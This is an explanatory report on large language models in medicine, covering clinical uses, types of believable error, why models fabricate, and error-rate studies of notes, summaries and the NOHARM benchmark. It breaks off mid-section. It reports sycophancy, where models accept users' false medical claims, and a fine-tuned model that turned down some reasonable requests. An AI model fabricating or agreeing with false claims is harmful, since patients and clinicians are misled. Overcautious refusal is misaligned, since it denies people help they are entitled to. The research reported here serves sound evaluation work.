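# Language models in medicine and the detection of believable errors

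## Where language models are used in medicine and what kinds of error they make

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Since about 2023, doctors have used these programs to write up consultations, summarize long patient records and look up treatments, and members of the public have asked them about their own symptoms. Some of the output contains *believable errors*, meaning that it is wrong or incomplete but seems correct to its intended user. Readers usually notice and discard garbled text or an absurd dose, but a believable error can end up in a patient's chart or prescription.

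### What a large language model is

Developers build a large language model ("model" for short) by training it on a vast body of text, including books, websites and scientific papers. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word-piece, or *token*, that could come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts billions of internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After enough repetitions, these numbers encode a good deal of grammar and medicine, because the text contained both. Further training on sample conversations and people's ratings of answers makes the model respond to questions instead of just continuing text. OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are general models of this kind, and some developers train them further on medical text.

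To answer, the model takes in the *prompt* (the user's question plus any documents and instructions that come with it), picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers. The model does not look up facts in a database as part of this process. Developers can add *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software first fetches documents such as guidelines or journal articles, and the model answers from them, usually with citations. The fetched documents change which tokens are likely, but the model still writes one token at a time, and a sentence may not match the document it cites.

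### The clinical uses

The American Medical Association (AMA), a national doctors' organisation, questioned 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026 for the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Its headline figure of 81% mixes use with mere awareness. The share with at least one AI application in their practice was 72%, up from 48% in 2024; another 9% were unsure which ones their practice offered. The survey covers AI of every sort, so some of the diagnostic tools in it may not be language models. By task, the shares were:

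| Task | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans, progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts, visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Use has probably grown since. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a November survey in which more than half of physicians said they use AI daily. The survey came from Doximity, which offers its own AI products to doctors.

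**Notes from recorded consultations.** An *ambient scribe* records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts a visit note, which the clinician reviews, edits and signs. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), a study by two Emory University researchers, covered the 2,784 US hospitals that used Epic, the country's largest supplier of electronic health records. It classed 1,744 of them (62.6%) as adopters in June 2025, including those in health systems that were still installing the product.

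A hospital's licence for a tool also doesn't mean that its doctors use it regularly. Vanderbilt University's *Enterprise wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) describes the launch of a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians in January 2025. By the end of March, 1,223 clinicians had tried it, and 20.1% of visit notes involved it. *Ambient AI adoption isn't going as planned — in a good way* (Bruce, 2026) reports that adoption at Stanford Health Care reached 48%, where executives had expected 30%. Clinicians who use scribes mostly seem to like them. Of the 209 Vanderbilt clinicians who answered a survey, 90.9% would be disappointed to lose theirs, although fewer than a quarter of those asked replied. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) summarises a trial of two scribes that improved some measures of burnout but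 still produced clinically significant inaccuracies.

The clinician who signs the note is unusually well placed to check it, because the visit is still fresh and some products keep the transcript. But clinicians lack time. The Emory researchers cite an estimate that clinicians spend nearly two hours on documentation for every hour with patients, and a scribe saves no time if checking its note takes as long as writing one. Anyone who opens the note a month later won't remember the visit and usually won't have a recording.

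**Record summaries.** Clinicians often read these summaries when they are meeting a patient for the first time, at an admission or a change of shift, with perhaps minutes to prepare. The record contains everything needed to check the summary, but a doctor with time to read the whole record would hardly need a summary. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports on a survey of 2,174 US hospitals. In 2024, 31.5% had generative AI (AI that produces new text or images) built into their record system, and a further 24.7% planned to add it within a year. Those figures count any generative function, so the AMA's 28% for chart summaries is the closer measure of this use.

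**Draft replies to patients.** Patients write to their clinics through online portals. The pandemic raised the volume of messages by 157%, and it has stayed at that level. Clinicians often answer them after working hours. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of models that draft these replies. The clinician sees the draft beneath the patient's message, can check it against the message and the chart, and either edits it or writes a new reply.

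In three studies of live systems, clinicians used 12%, 20% and 17.5% of the drafted replies, and in the third study the rate rose to 35.8% at follow-up. All three tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, so current rates may well be higher. It is unclear whether drafts save time, since doctors with access to them in another study spent longer reading and no less time replying. Patients read the messages after the clinician and have the least information for judging them. In one of the reviewed studies, patients could not tell whether a person or a machine had written the message in 76% of cases.

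**Decision support for clinicians.** *Clinical decision support* is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations. Older forms include drug-interaction alerts. In the newer form, the clinician types a question about a case into a text box. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an October 2026 analysis of OpenEvidence, a platform that answers with citations. OpenEvidence's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Of the questions, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management; diagnosis accounted for 13.9%.

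In the same analysis, clinicians often asked about fields other than their own. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) notes that the share of such questions ranged from 35% in one specialty to 88% in emergency medicine. The nature of emergency work partly explains the higher figure. Clinicians can open the cited papers, but their quickest check is their own knowledge, which is weakest on these questions. *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article on the French-language site iamedicale.org, relays a warning from the journal's editorial that a reference does not guarantee that the source was read correctly or is relevant to the patient. Three of the study's authors work for the company, and the study measured use but not whether the answers were right.

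In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) gave 101 generalist physicians written cases, some with access to a chatbot. When the physicians used it, their conversations were short, averaging 1.8 exchanges per case.

**Chatbots for the public.** OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users ask it about healthcare each week, and that over 40 million people do so each day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026), the company says more than 230 million people ask health and wellness questions each week. Independent polls in the United States find lower use than OpenAI's own survey, in which three in five adults had used AI for health within three months. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found 32% over a whole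 year. KFF's figure seems safer to use because KFF is a health policy research organisation that doesn't sell a chatbot.

A patient or relative may have all evening to check an answer but little to check it against beyond a web search. Some have no doctor to ask. KFF reported that 19% of those in the March poll who used AI for health information gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% gave the lack of a regular provider. OpenAI adds that seven in ten US health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. That is not far above the 63% expected if conversations were spread evenly around the clock. Chatbots have not displaced doctors so far. PBS's *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* reports that about eight in ten adults sought health information from a professional in the past year.

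### The kinds of error

A *fabrication* is a statement that neither the patient record nor medical evidence supports. Most of the literature uses the word "hallucination", which *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) extends to any misleading medical content. One of the paper's examples comes from automatic transcription. A speaker described falling ill with a virus, and the transcript added two statements the speaker never made, first that they took no medication and then that they took "Hyperactivated Antibiotics". A clinician would notice the second because no such drug exists, but the first is believable.

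A *wrong inference from true facts* is harder to catch because each fact is correct when checked on its own. Suppose a chart records that a patient stopped taking a blood thinner in May and had a stomach bleed in June, and a summary reads "blood thinner stopped because of stomach bleed". Both events happened, but the bleed can't be why the patient stopped the drug, because it came afterward. A future doctor might withhold the drug because of this mistake.

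An *omission* is something clinically important that the output leaves out. For example, a patient mentions at the door that climbing stairs now brings on chest pain, but the drafted note covers only the sore knee. Proofreading the note will not reveal the omission, because every sentence in it is accurate. The reader has to remember or look up what is missing.

*Outdated advice* is advice that used to be correct. A model asked for the current guideline on high blood pressure may give the drug recommendation from an edition that experts have since replaced. The advice may match a genuine document, so a reader who finds the old guideline will take it as confirmation.

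The last kind of error is a *true statement whose source is hidden*. For example, a summary correctly lists a patient's penicillin allergy but doesn't show whether the entry came from an allergist's test or from a relative's remark in the emergency department ten years ago. The summary lacks *provenance*, meaning the document, author and date from which a statement was drawn. The output contains no false claim, but the omission is still a defect because the reader cannot tell a true statement from a fabricated one without searching the record.

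### Fluency and severity

Errors in a language model's output can be hard to notice because the model produces false sentences by the same process as true ones, and in the same professional register. In a colleague's handwritten note, carelessness tends to show in misspelt drug names or broken sentences, so the reader knows where to look twice. Kim and colleagues point out that models' medical errors often use correct specialist terms and follow an apparently coherent logic, so recognising them takes expertise. How believable an error is therefore depends on the reader. A pharmacist may spot a wrong dose at once, while a patient reading the same sentence has no reason to doubt it.

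Judging a tool requires considering how severe its errors are as well as how many it makes, since one missed allergy matters more than ten wrong middle initials. NOHARM, a test of medical advice built by Wu and colleagues, therefore gives severe errors more weight than mild ones. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions across 100 real cases by how far the benefit of each outweighed its harm. The test counts both *errors of commission* (recommending something inappropriate) and omissions, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

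The researchers also scored a hypothetical adviser that recommended nothing. It would never fabricate anything, but it had the potential to cause severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any AI system in their main comparison. A tool that avoids errors by saying very little can therefore be more dangerous than one that says more. Evaluations need to compare a tool's mistakes with those doctors make without it and with the harm of leaving a patient untreated.

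### Terms for checking and testing

A *flag* is a mark in the interface telling the reader that a statement may be wrong or unsupported. Suppose a summary contains 200 statements, 10 of which are wrong. A checking program flags 20 statements, including 8 of the wrong ones. The program's *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged statements that are wrong, is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Its *sensitivity*, the share of wrong statements that it flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. A clinician who checks every flag will look into 12 false alarms, and two errors will remain unflagged.

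Some systems state a confidence level with each answer. *Calibration* is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. In a well-calibrated system, about 90% of the answers given at 90% confidence are correct. *Abstention* means that the system declines to answer, or passes the case to a person, when it is too uncertain.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Wu and colleagues note that high accuracy can make this worse, since a reader who keeps finding correct answers has less reason to check. The aim is *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so a doctor who ignores the tool altogether also fails at this.

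A hospital can evaluate a tool in several ways before using it in patient care. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test questions with agreed answers, such as NOHARM. In a *silent trial*, the system runs on live cases but its output does not affect care, so staff can compare its advice with what happened. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The stated use matters because evidence that a scribe is safe for a clinician who was in the room is only weak evidence that a summary is safe for a clinician who was not.

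## How a model comes to state something false and believable

Most believable errors come from a language model working as designed. Training favours text that sounds likely, and the usual ways of grading models reward a guess over an answer of "I don't know". The prompt can also contribute to errors by including a false detail, a confusing sequence of events or a clinically irrelevant remark. Omissions have some additional causes.

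### Likely text and the reward for guessing

A sentence that is likely in medical writing may still be wrong for a particular patient. In *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology*, GPT-5 repeatedly suggested 4 mg of zoledronic acid, a bone-strengthening drug, every six months for three years. Doctors use that schedule for osteoporosis. Cancer patients typically get the drug every 3 to 12 weeks, generally for no more than two years before a reassessment. Three of the four expert raters called the advice incorrect, and only one called it a hallucination.

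Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, work out how much error this kind of training should produce. Their proof compares writing with a simpler task, sorting sentences into valid and invalid. Any language model can do the sorting if one labels a sentence valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They then prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

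Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid answers divided by the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures how far off the model's probabilities are at the threshold. Both are usually small. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". Standard training pushes δ towards zero. A model that can't tell true statements from false ones on some topic will therefore write falsehoods about it.

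Sorting true statements from false ones fails when the facts follow no pattern. A model can learn the regularities of spelling from examples, but nothing about a person predicts their birthday. The paper derives that, for such facts, the error rate after the first stage of training should be at least about the share of facts that appeared only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong, even if the text contained no mistakes.

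Some medical facts are arbitrary, like birthdays, and a model can't work them out from a general pattern. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 supplied 300 references on neurocritical care. Of these, 85 (28.3%) matched no existing publication and another 80 contained some inaccuracy. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.6, on reading Indian outpatient prescriptions. Most of the fabrications about medicines concerned the generic name, which the prescription never shows and the model had to infer from the brand. A wrong active ingredient on an otherwise real entry was more common than an invented drug, and is harder to spot.

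A model has much less need to guess when the prompt supplies the facts. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) checked 135 letters asking insurers to approve treatment and found no confirmed fabrication. The prompts contained all the relevant clinical data. According to the paper, errors are likely to be more common in ordinary use, where prompts often leave some of that data out.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while answering "I don't know" scores zero, so developers who tune for high scores end up with models that guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and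 the tenth gave partial credit.

The proposed remedy is to charge for mistakes and to state the charge in the question. The test sets a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point and should abstain. One that is 95% sure can expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points and should answer. At t = 0 the penalty vanishes, which gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

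The paper supports this rule with theory and its review of benchmarks, but doesn't test whether a model trained under the rule fabricates less. The rule also requires a usable estimate of the model's confidence, which methods such as semantic entropy (comparing the meanings of several answers to one question) are meant to provide.

### False details in the prompt

Other errors start with a false detail in the user's prompt. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, sign or medical condition. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". Six models gave 5,400 answers under three conditions: standard settings, a prompt with a caution added,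 and a setting that removes randomness from token selection. An answer counted as a hallucination if it elaborated on the invented detail.

Between 50% and 82% of answers went along with the invented detail, depending on the model and the condition. Cautioning the models cut the average from 66% to 44%, and cut the rate for GPT-4o, the best performer, from 53% to 23%. Removing randomness from the models' choice of words made no significant difference, which suggests that going along with the detail was usually the most likely continuation rather than a result of chance.

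Models may make believable false statements partly because of how medical words are built. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) attached real drug endings to meaningless stems to make names such as "dimicillin". Models described this nonexistent drug as an antibiotic, apparently based only on the ending "-cillin". They answered more cautiously when the ending was also invented, as in "dimiglimto".

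In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the planted-detail test on GPT-5. It adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. With a caution in the prompt, GPT-5's rate fell to 7.67%. GPT-5 could apparently recognise most of the invented details, but it didn't check for them by default.

Asking a model to look for errors doesn't always work, though. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes a 2026 study from the same group, in which physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. Twenty models were prompted to identify incorrect or fabricated information, but they still accepted the false recommendation nearly half the time. They accepted health rumours from social media much less often, so the formal style of a clinical note may make models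 more likely to accept a false statement. If so, an error that a doctor types into a discharge note could easily end up in a model's summary of it.

Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 orthodontic questions to five models, including Claude Opus 4.5, in May and June 2026. Forty-five of the questions contained an invented element. Of the 500 answers, 65 (13%) included an error that could change treatment. The rate varied little between models, from 10% to 16%, and the models tended to make these errors on the same questions. The scoring rules partly explain this pattern, because most errors of that severity could be counted only on the 45 questions with an invented element.

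A model may also go along with a user's false claim even when it has the knowledge to reject it, which researchers call *sycophancy*. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested models with requests that treated a drug's brand and generic names as different medicines, similar to asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. GPT-4 and GPT-4o complied in all 50 cases, although both could match such names almost perfectly. When the prompt allowed refusal and told the models to recall the facts first, they refused and gave the right reason in 94% of cases. Patients can make the same kind of mistake innocently. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) tested models on 585 cancer questions that each contained a false assumption, and no leading model of the time corrected the assumption in more than 30% of them.

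Models agree with false claims less often when the claims concern ordinary medical facts. For *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials on five openly available models. The models agreed with a false claim in 2.5% of trials when the user included it in the first question, and in 7.0% when the user raised it to dispute a correct answer. In these disputes, the models agreed more often with users who said they were physicians (9.0%) than with laypeople (5.1%), so a clinician who misremembers something is more likely than a layperson to get agreement.

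These rates are far below those for planted details, probably because the training text contained more evidence against the false claims here. The claims contradicted information from US National Institutes of Health websites, which may have appeared many times in that text, whereas hardly any text mentions that serum neurostatin doesn't exist.

### Time and cause in long records

A patient's record may hold hundreds of notes by different people, some of them copied from earlier notes. The model receives them as one long text and has to work out the order of events from scattered dates and phrases like "last spring". Sentences like "Stopped the blood thinner because of a bleed" are common in medical writing, so the model may write one even when the bleed came a month after the drug was stopped.

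Kim and colleagues had models put the events of published *New England Journal of Medicine* cases in chronological order, and physicians marked the errors. In the paper's example, the model wrongly reported an irregular pulse among the patient's emergency department findings.

Gaps in the record cause mistakes too. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study in African primary care, found fabricated or inaccurate content in 50 of 1,469 responses (3.4%). One response treated a missing entry as a normal finding, stating that there were no signs of dehydration when the clinician's note hadn't mentioned hydration. In *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, a model in Taiwan sometimes produced an average body temperature that no one had recorded. The developers tightened the prompts and had nurses confirm every note,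 but still judged the risk unacceptable, so they stopped using the model for vital signs and now display the recorded values directly.

Whether a model mistakes correlation for cause depends partly on what the user asks for. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, on data that showed a correlation but were too weak to establish a cause. When the prompt was framed academically, the models declined to draw a causal conclusion in 92–100% of answers. When it asked for practical advice on the same data, they declined in 7–18%. The scenarios were about companies adopting AI, so the effect in medicine could be larger or smaller, but clinical requests also tend to be practical.

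### Details that should not matter

Any word in a prompt can affect the answer, even one with no bearing on the diagnosis. In their GPT-5 study, Omar and colleagues also ran 500 emergency cases with 32 different labels for the patient's social group, and once with no label, while keeping the clinical facts the same. GPT-5 assigned higher urgency but less advanced testing to several historically marginalised groups. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, it recommended a mental-health assessment in every case, whereas GPT-4o had done so in 41–73% of cases for comparable groups. A doctor who sees one of these answers is unlikely to notice the problem, because the recommendation may look reasonable and the doctor can't compare it with an answer for the same patient under a different label.

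A patient's own theory can also mislead a model. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, tested this on 1,273 cases from US medical licensing questions, with a second model playing the patient. In one version, the patient described the case neutrally. In the other, the patient favoured a wrong diagnosis and stressed the details that fitted it, while still mentioning the rest. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, and GPT-3.5's fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The paper also reports that more than a third of errors matched the patient's theory, but this is weaker evidence, since random errors among three wrong options would match it a third of the time.

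### How needed actions go missing

Most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, and several of the causes above contribute to them. A summary has to leave out most of the record, and a model tends to keep what such summaries usually contain, so it may leave out an unusual fact that matters most for a particular patient. A narrow question can also lead to an omission. A doctor who asks only for the dose of a drug may get the right dose but no reminder that the patient first needs a kidney test.

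A request for clear advice can also lead a model to leave out further checks. Okumura counted an answer as cautious only if it met criteria that included proposing such checks. When the prompt asked for concrete recommendations or a rationale, only 1 of 200 answers met the criteria. A short follow-up asking the models to reconsider the causal relationships restored caution in 71–100% of cases, so they were able to produce the content they had left out. Okumura suspects the cause is training that rewards answers people find helpful, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

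Penalties for wrong answers could make omissions worse. The scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues gives abstaining a score of zero, but failing to recommend a needed treatment can hurt the patient. Suppose a correct recommendation earns 1 point, an unneeded one loses 9, and leaving out a needed one also loses 9. If p is the probability that the patient needs the treatment, the expected score is p − 9(1 − p) for recommending it and −9p for leaving it out. Recommending is better once p exceeds 9/19, or about 47%, so a model that waited until it was 90% sure would leave out too much. The model could also mention the treatment and say how uncertain it is, which a choice between answering and abstaining doesn't allow.

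### What better models and medical training change

Larger models are generally better at rejecting false claims. In the 20-model study, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of false claims on average, while those with over 30 billion typically accepted fewer than 25%. Size is not the only factor, though. In the trials by Ping and colleagues, when the user objected to a correct answer, GPT-OSS-120B abandoned it less than 1% of the time, but a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so 14% of the time. Putting the verified answer in the prompt only reduced the rate across the five models from 7.8% to 6.3%.

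Models that reason at length before answering seem to handle slanted descriptions and complicated records better. When Zuo and colleagues had a reasoning model make the diagnosis from the finished consultation, accuracy on the slanted cases rose by about 10 to 39 percentage points for most models. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* found that two reasoning models analysed medical records better than their general-purpose counterparts.

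The 2026 models still guess at rare facts, as the invented references and generic names show. Newer releases don't reliably have lower omission rates either. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast on clinical readiness of ChatGPT-5*, GPT-5 had an omission rate of 22.2% when reading medical images, compared with 16.2% for the older GPT-4V.

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. The evidence suggests that fine-tuning on medical text does not cure these problems. Mo and colleagues compared a general model, Qwen2.5-7B, with Meditron3-7B, a medical version of the same model. On a multiple-choice test of what drugs are, Qwen failed to reliably tell real names from nonsense for 250 of 653 drugs and Meditron for 242. On open-ended questions, Qwen failed for 258 and Meditron for 474, because Meditron treated almost anything as a real drug. Both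 models are small, so larger ones may behave differently. Kim and colleagues also found that medical models started out less resistant to hallucination than newer general ones, though the difference in age could explain that gap.

Fine-tuning works better if the examples show a model when to object. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 300 illogical drug requests paired with refusals. It then refused all 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs that weren't in its training examples, up from 12 before fine-tuning, and gave the correct reason for 79 of them. The refusals carried over to questions about singers, writers and geography, but the tuned model also turned down 5 of 20 reasonable requests.

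## How often errors occur in notes, record summaries and clinical advice

Published error rates for language models in medicine range from about 1% to more than 40%. Some of this variation reflects real differences between tools, but much of it comes from what researchers counted. Some studies report errors per sentence, some count documents with at least one error, and others count cases in which following the output could severely harm the patient.

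### Notes from consultations

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, report what they believe was the largest hand-checked study of model-written notes up to then. All of them worked for Tortus AI, which had its own note-writing product. They had a June 2023 version of GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each on 25 transcripts, which produced 450 notes containing 12,999 sentences. Two doctors used software called CREOLA to check each sentence of a note against the transcript and each sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled their disagreements.

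The doctors found 191 sentences (1.47%) that the transcript didn't support. They judged 84 of these (44%) to be major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. Eighty-two of the unsupported sentences were invented, 56 contradicted a clinically relevant fact, 33 mixed up unrelated topics and 20 gave a cause that nobody had stated. The contradictions worried the researchers most, because someone who reads the note later can't tell which version is true.

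Major fabrications were most common in the plan (21%), followed by the assessment (10.5%) and the symptoms (5.2%). Colleagues and the patient use the plan to decide what to do next, so a mistake there can lead directly to a wrong action.

Omissions were more common than fabrications. Of 49,590 transcript sentences, 1,712 (3.45%) held relevant information that the note left out, and 286 of these omissions (16.7%) were major. More than half of the major omissions concerned the patient's current problem, and another 35% concerned the patient's medical, medication, family or social history. Asgari and colleagues stress that a fabrication was more likely than an omission to be major. But there were so many more omissions that major omissions still outnumbered the 84 major fabrications, with about 0.64 per note compared with 0.19.

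These averages combine very different results from good and bad prompts. One prompt led to 4 major fabrications and 24 major omissions in 25 notes. The counts fell to 1 and 10 after the researchers revised it to tell the model, among other things, to record important negative findings and to write "unknown" where the transcript gave no answer. Another set-up, in which the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note, led to 25 major fabrications and 47 major omissions. This one experiment accounts for 30% of the major fabrications in the whole study. A product that uses the same model could therefore do much better or much worse than the average of 1.47%.

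Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best prompts produce fewer errors than human note-takers make. They base the comparison on an earlier study by Moramarco and colleagues, which found an average of one error and four omissions per human note. If minor omissions are counted, the 25 notes written with the revised prompt had 84 omissions, or 3.4 per note, which is only slightly below the human average. The company also had clinicians write notes from transcripts, and these had slightly more fabrications than the model's notes but fewer omissions. On this evidence, a well-prompted model from 2023 was roughly as accurate as a doctor at this task, with a different mix of errors.

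### From sentences to whole documents

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) appears to report far worse performance. It tested GPT-4 on 100 adult visits to a San Francisco hospital's emergency department. Of the model's summaries, 42% contained a fabrication, 47% omitted something clinically relevant and 10% reported information inaccurately. Only 33% had no errors, compared with 10% for the older GPT-3.5-turbo.

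Most of the difference between 42% and 1.47% could come from the unit of counting. If each sentence has probability r of being wrong, and errors fall independently, the probability that a document of n sentences contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The notes in the CREOLA study averaged 29 sentences. At r = 1.47% per sentence, about 35% of such notes would contain a fabrication. The true share could be lower if errors cluster in a few notes, and it can't exceed 42%, because the 191 fabricated sentences can appear in at most 191 of the 450 notes. So the two studies may describe similar performance.

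Kornblith's study also scored each error's potential for harm from 0 to 7. The average was 0.57, and only three errors in 100 visits scored 4 ("potential for permanent harm") or higher. A tool with an error in most of its documents may still make few dangerous errors, although three per 100 visits would add up quickly in a busy department.

### Summaries of the record

A summary of a patient's record draws on far more text than a visit note does, and the tool must choose which documents to use. In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated a summary tool built into the Epic record system at a health system with seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the main results. The tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters. The researchers built a program that split each summary into its smallest factual claims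 and looked for fabrications. In the 671 summaries not used to develop or validate the program, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims, an average of about seven of the 60 claims in each summary.

Yesil Science takes this to mean that nearly one in eight clinical facts was fabricated, but the program's flags could be wrong. Physicians checked 295 claims from only five summaries and agreed with the program on 96.95% of them, which leaves about nine disagreements. Assuming the same pattern held elsewhere, the real fabrication rate would be about 9% if all nine were false alarms and about 15% if all nine were missed fabrications.

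Both figures are far above the 1.47% for visit notes. The unit of counting doesn't explain the gap, since a sentence often contains several claims and a rate per sentence would probably be even higher. The length of the record is one plausible cause, but the studies also used different tools and different ways of finding errors.

On average, the tool used 5.8% of the available notes. Many notes in a long record are old, repetitive or irrelevant to the current admission, so it may not have missed anything important. But a fact that appears only in the notes it didn't use can't reach the summary, and checking the summary's claims one by one won't reveal the omission. The summaries also varied when regenerated, and only 37.9% of the 385 pairs compared had the same meaning. Two clinicians who ask for a summary of the same patient may therefore read different accounts.

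Of the clinicians surveyed, 97.8% found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. The others' caution seems justified, since a typical summary had seven flagged claims.

Clinicians' ratings of summaries are a poor substitute for checking the summaries for errors. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians gave feedback on 208 summaries of real patients' charts, and 133 (64%) got positive feedback. The physicians' comments mentioned missing or erroneous information and excessive length. A physician can approve a summary without noticing what is wrong with it, so the ratings don't show that 64% of the summaries were accurate.

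Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, compared summaries of hospital stays drafted by a model with those written by physicians. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, the pilot covered 100 general medicine admissions. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the model's drafts than of the physicians', but senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the summaries that had started as model drafts. The amount of editing is therefore a misleading measure of accuracy, since doctors may overlook errors.

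Results from a newer model look better. TechTarget describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford in which a system using Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted these summaries every night for 11 hospital physicians, who could use or ignore them. The summaries had low potential for harm, and the study linked the tool to less burnout and modest time savings. A pilot with only 11 physicians can provide little evidence about rare but serious mistakes.

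### Clinical advice and the NOHARM benchmark

Advice is harder to check than a note because there is no transcript to compare it with, so experts first have to decide what good advice would contain. Wu and colleagues did this for NOHARM using electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to ask a specialist about a patient. From 4,356 consultations in 2023 and 2024, they selected and approved ten cases in each of ten specialties, and altered incidental details to protect patients' identities. Specialists also picked ten changes to each case that should make no difference to the advice, such as an extra item of medical history. This gave 1,000 variants alongside the 100 original cases.

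Eight models then suggested good and bad actions for each case, and the researchers merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 distinct actions. Three physicians from a panel of 29, including 23 specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9, giving 12,747 ratings in total. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more counts as a harmful omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less counts as a harmful error of commission. Errors are more severe when the rating is closer to either end of the scale, but an error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

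One case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. She wanted to continue treatment, and her next dose was two weeks away. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling that dose and urgently referring her to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro called it reasonable to try the drug again cautiously, and suggested protective drugs, a slower infusion and close monitoring. This advice is believable because a careful doctor would take such precautions, but Wu and colleagues present it as the weaker response.

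The main score combines two quantities. *Precision* is the share of the recommended actions that the physicians considered appropriate, and *recall* is the share of the appropriate actions that the system recommended. Both give mild, moderate and severe items weights of 1, 8 and 24. The overall score, called *F1*, is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

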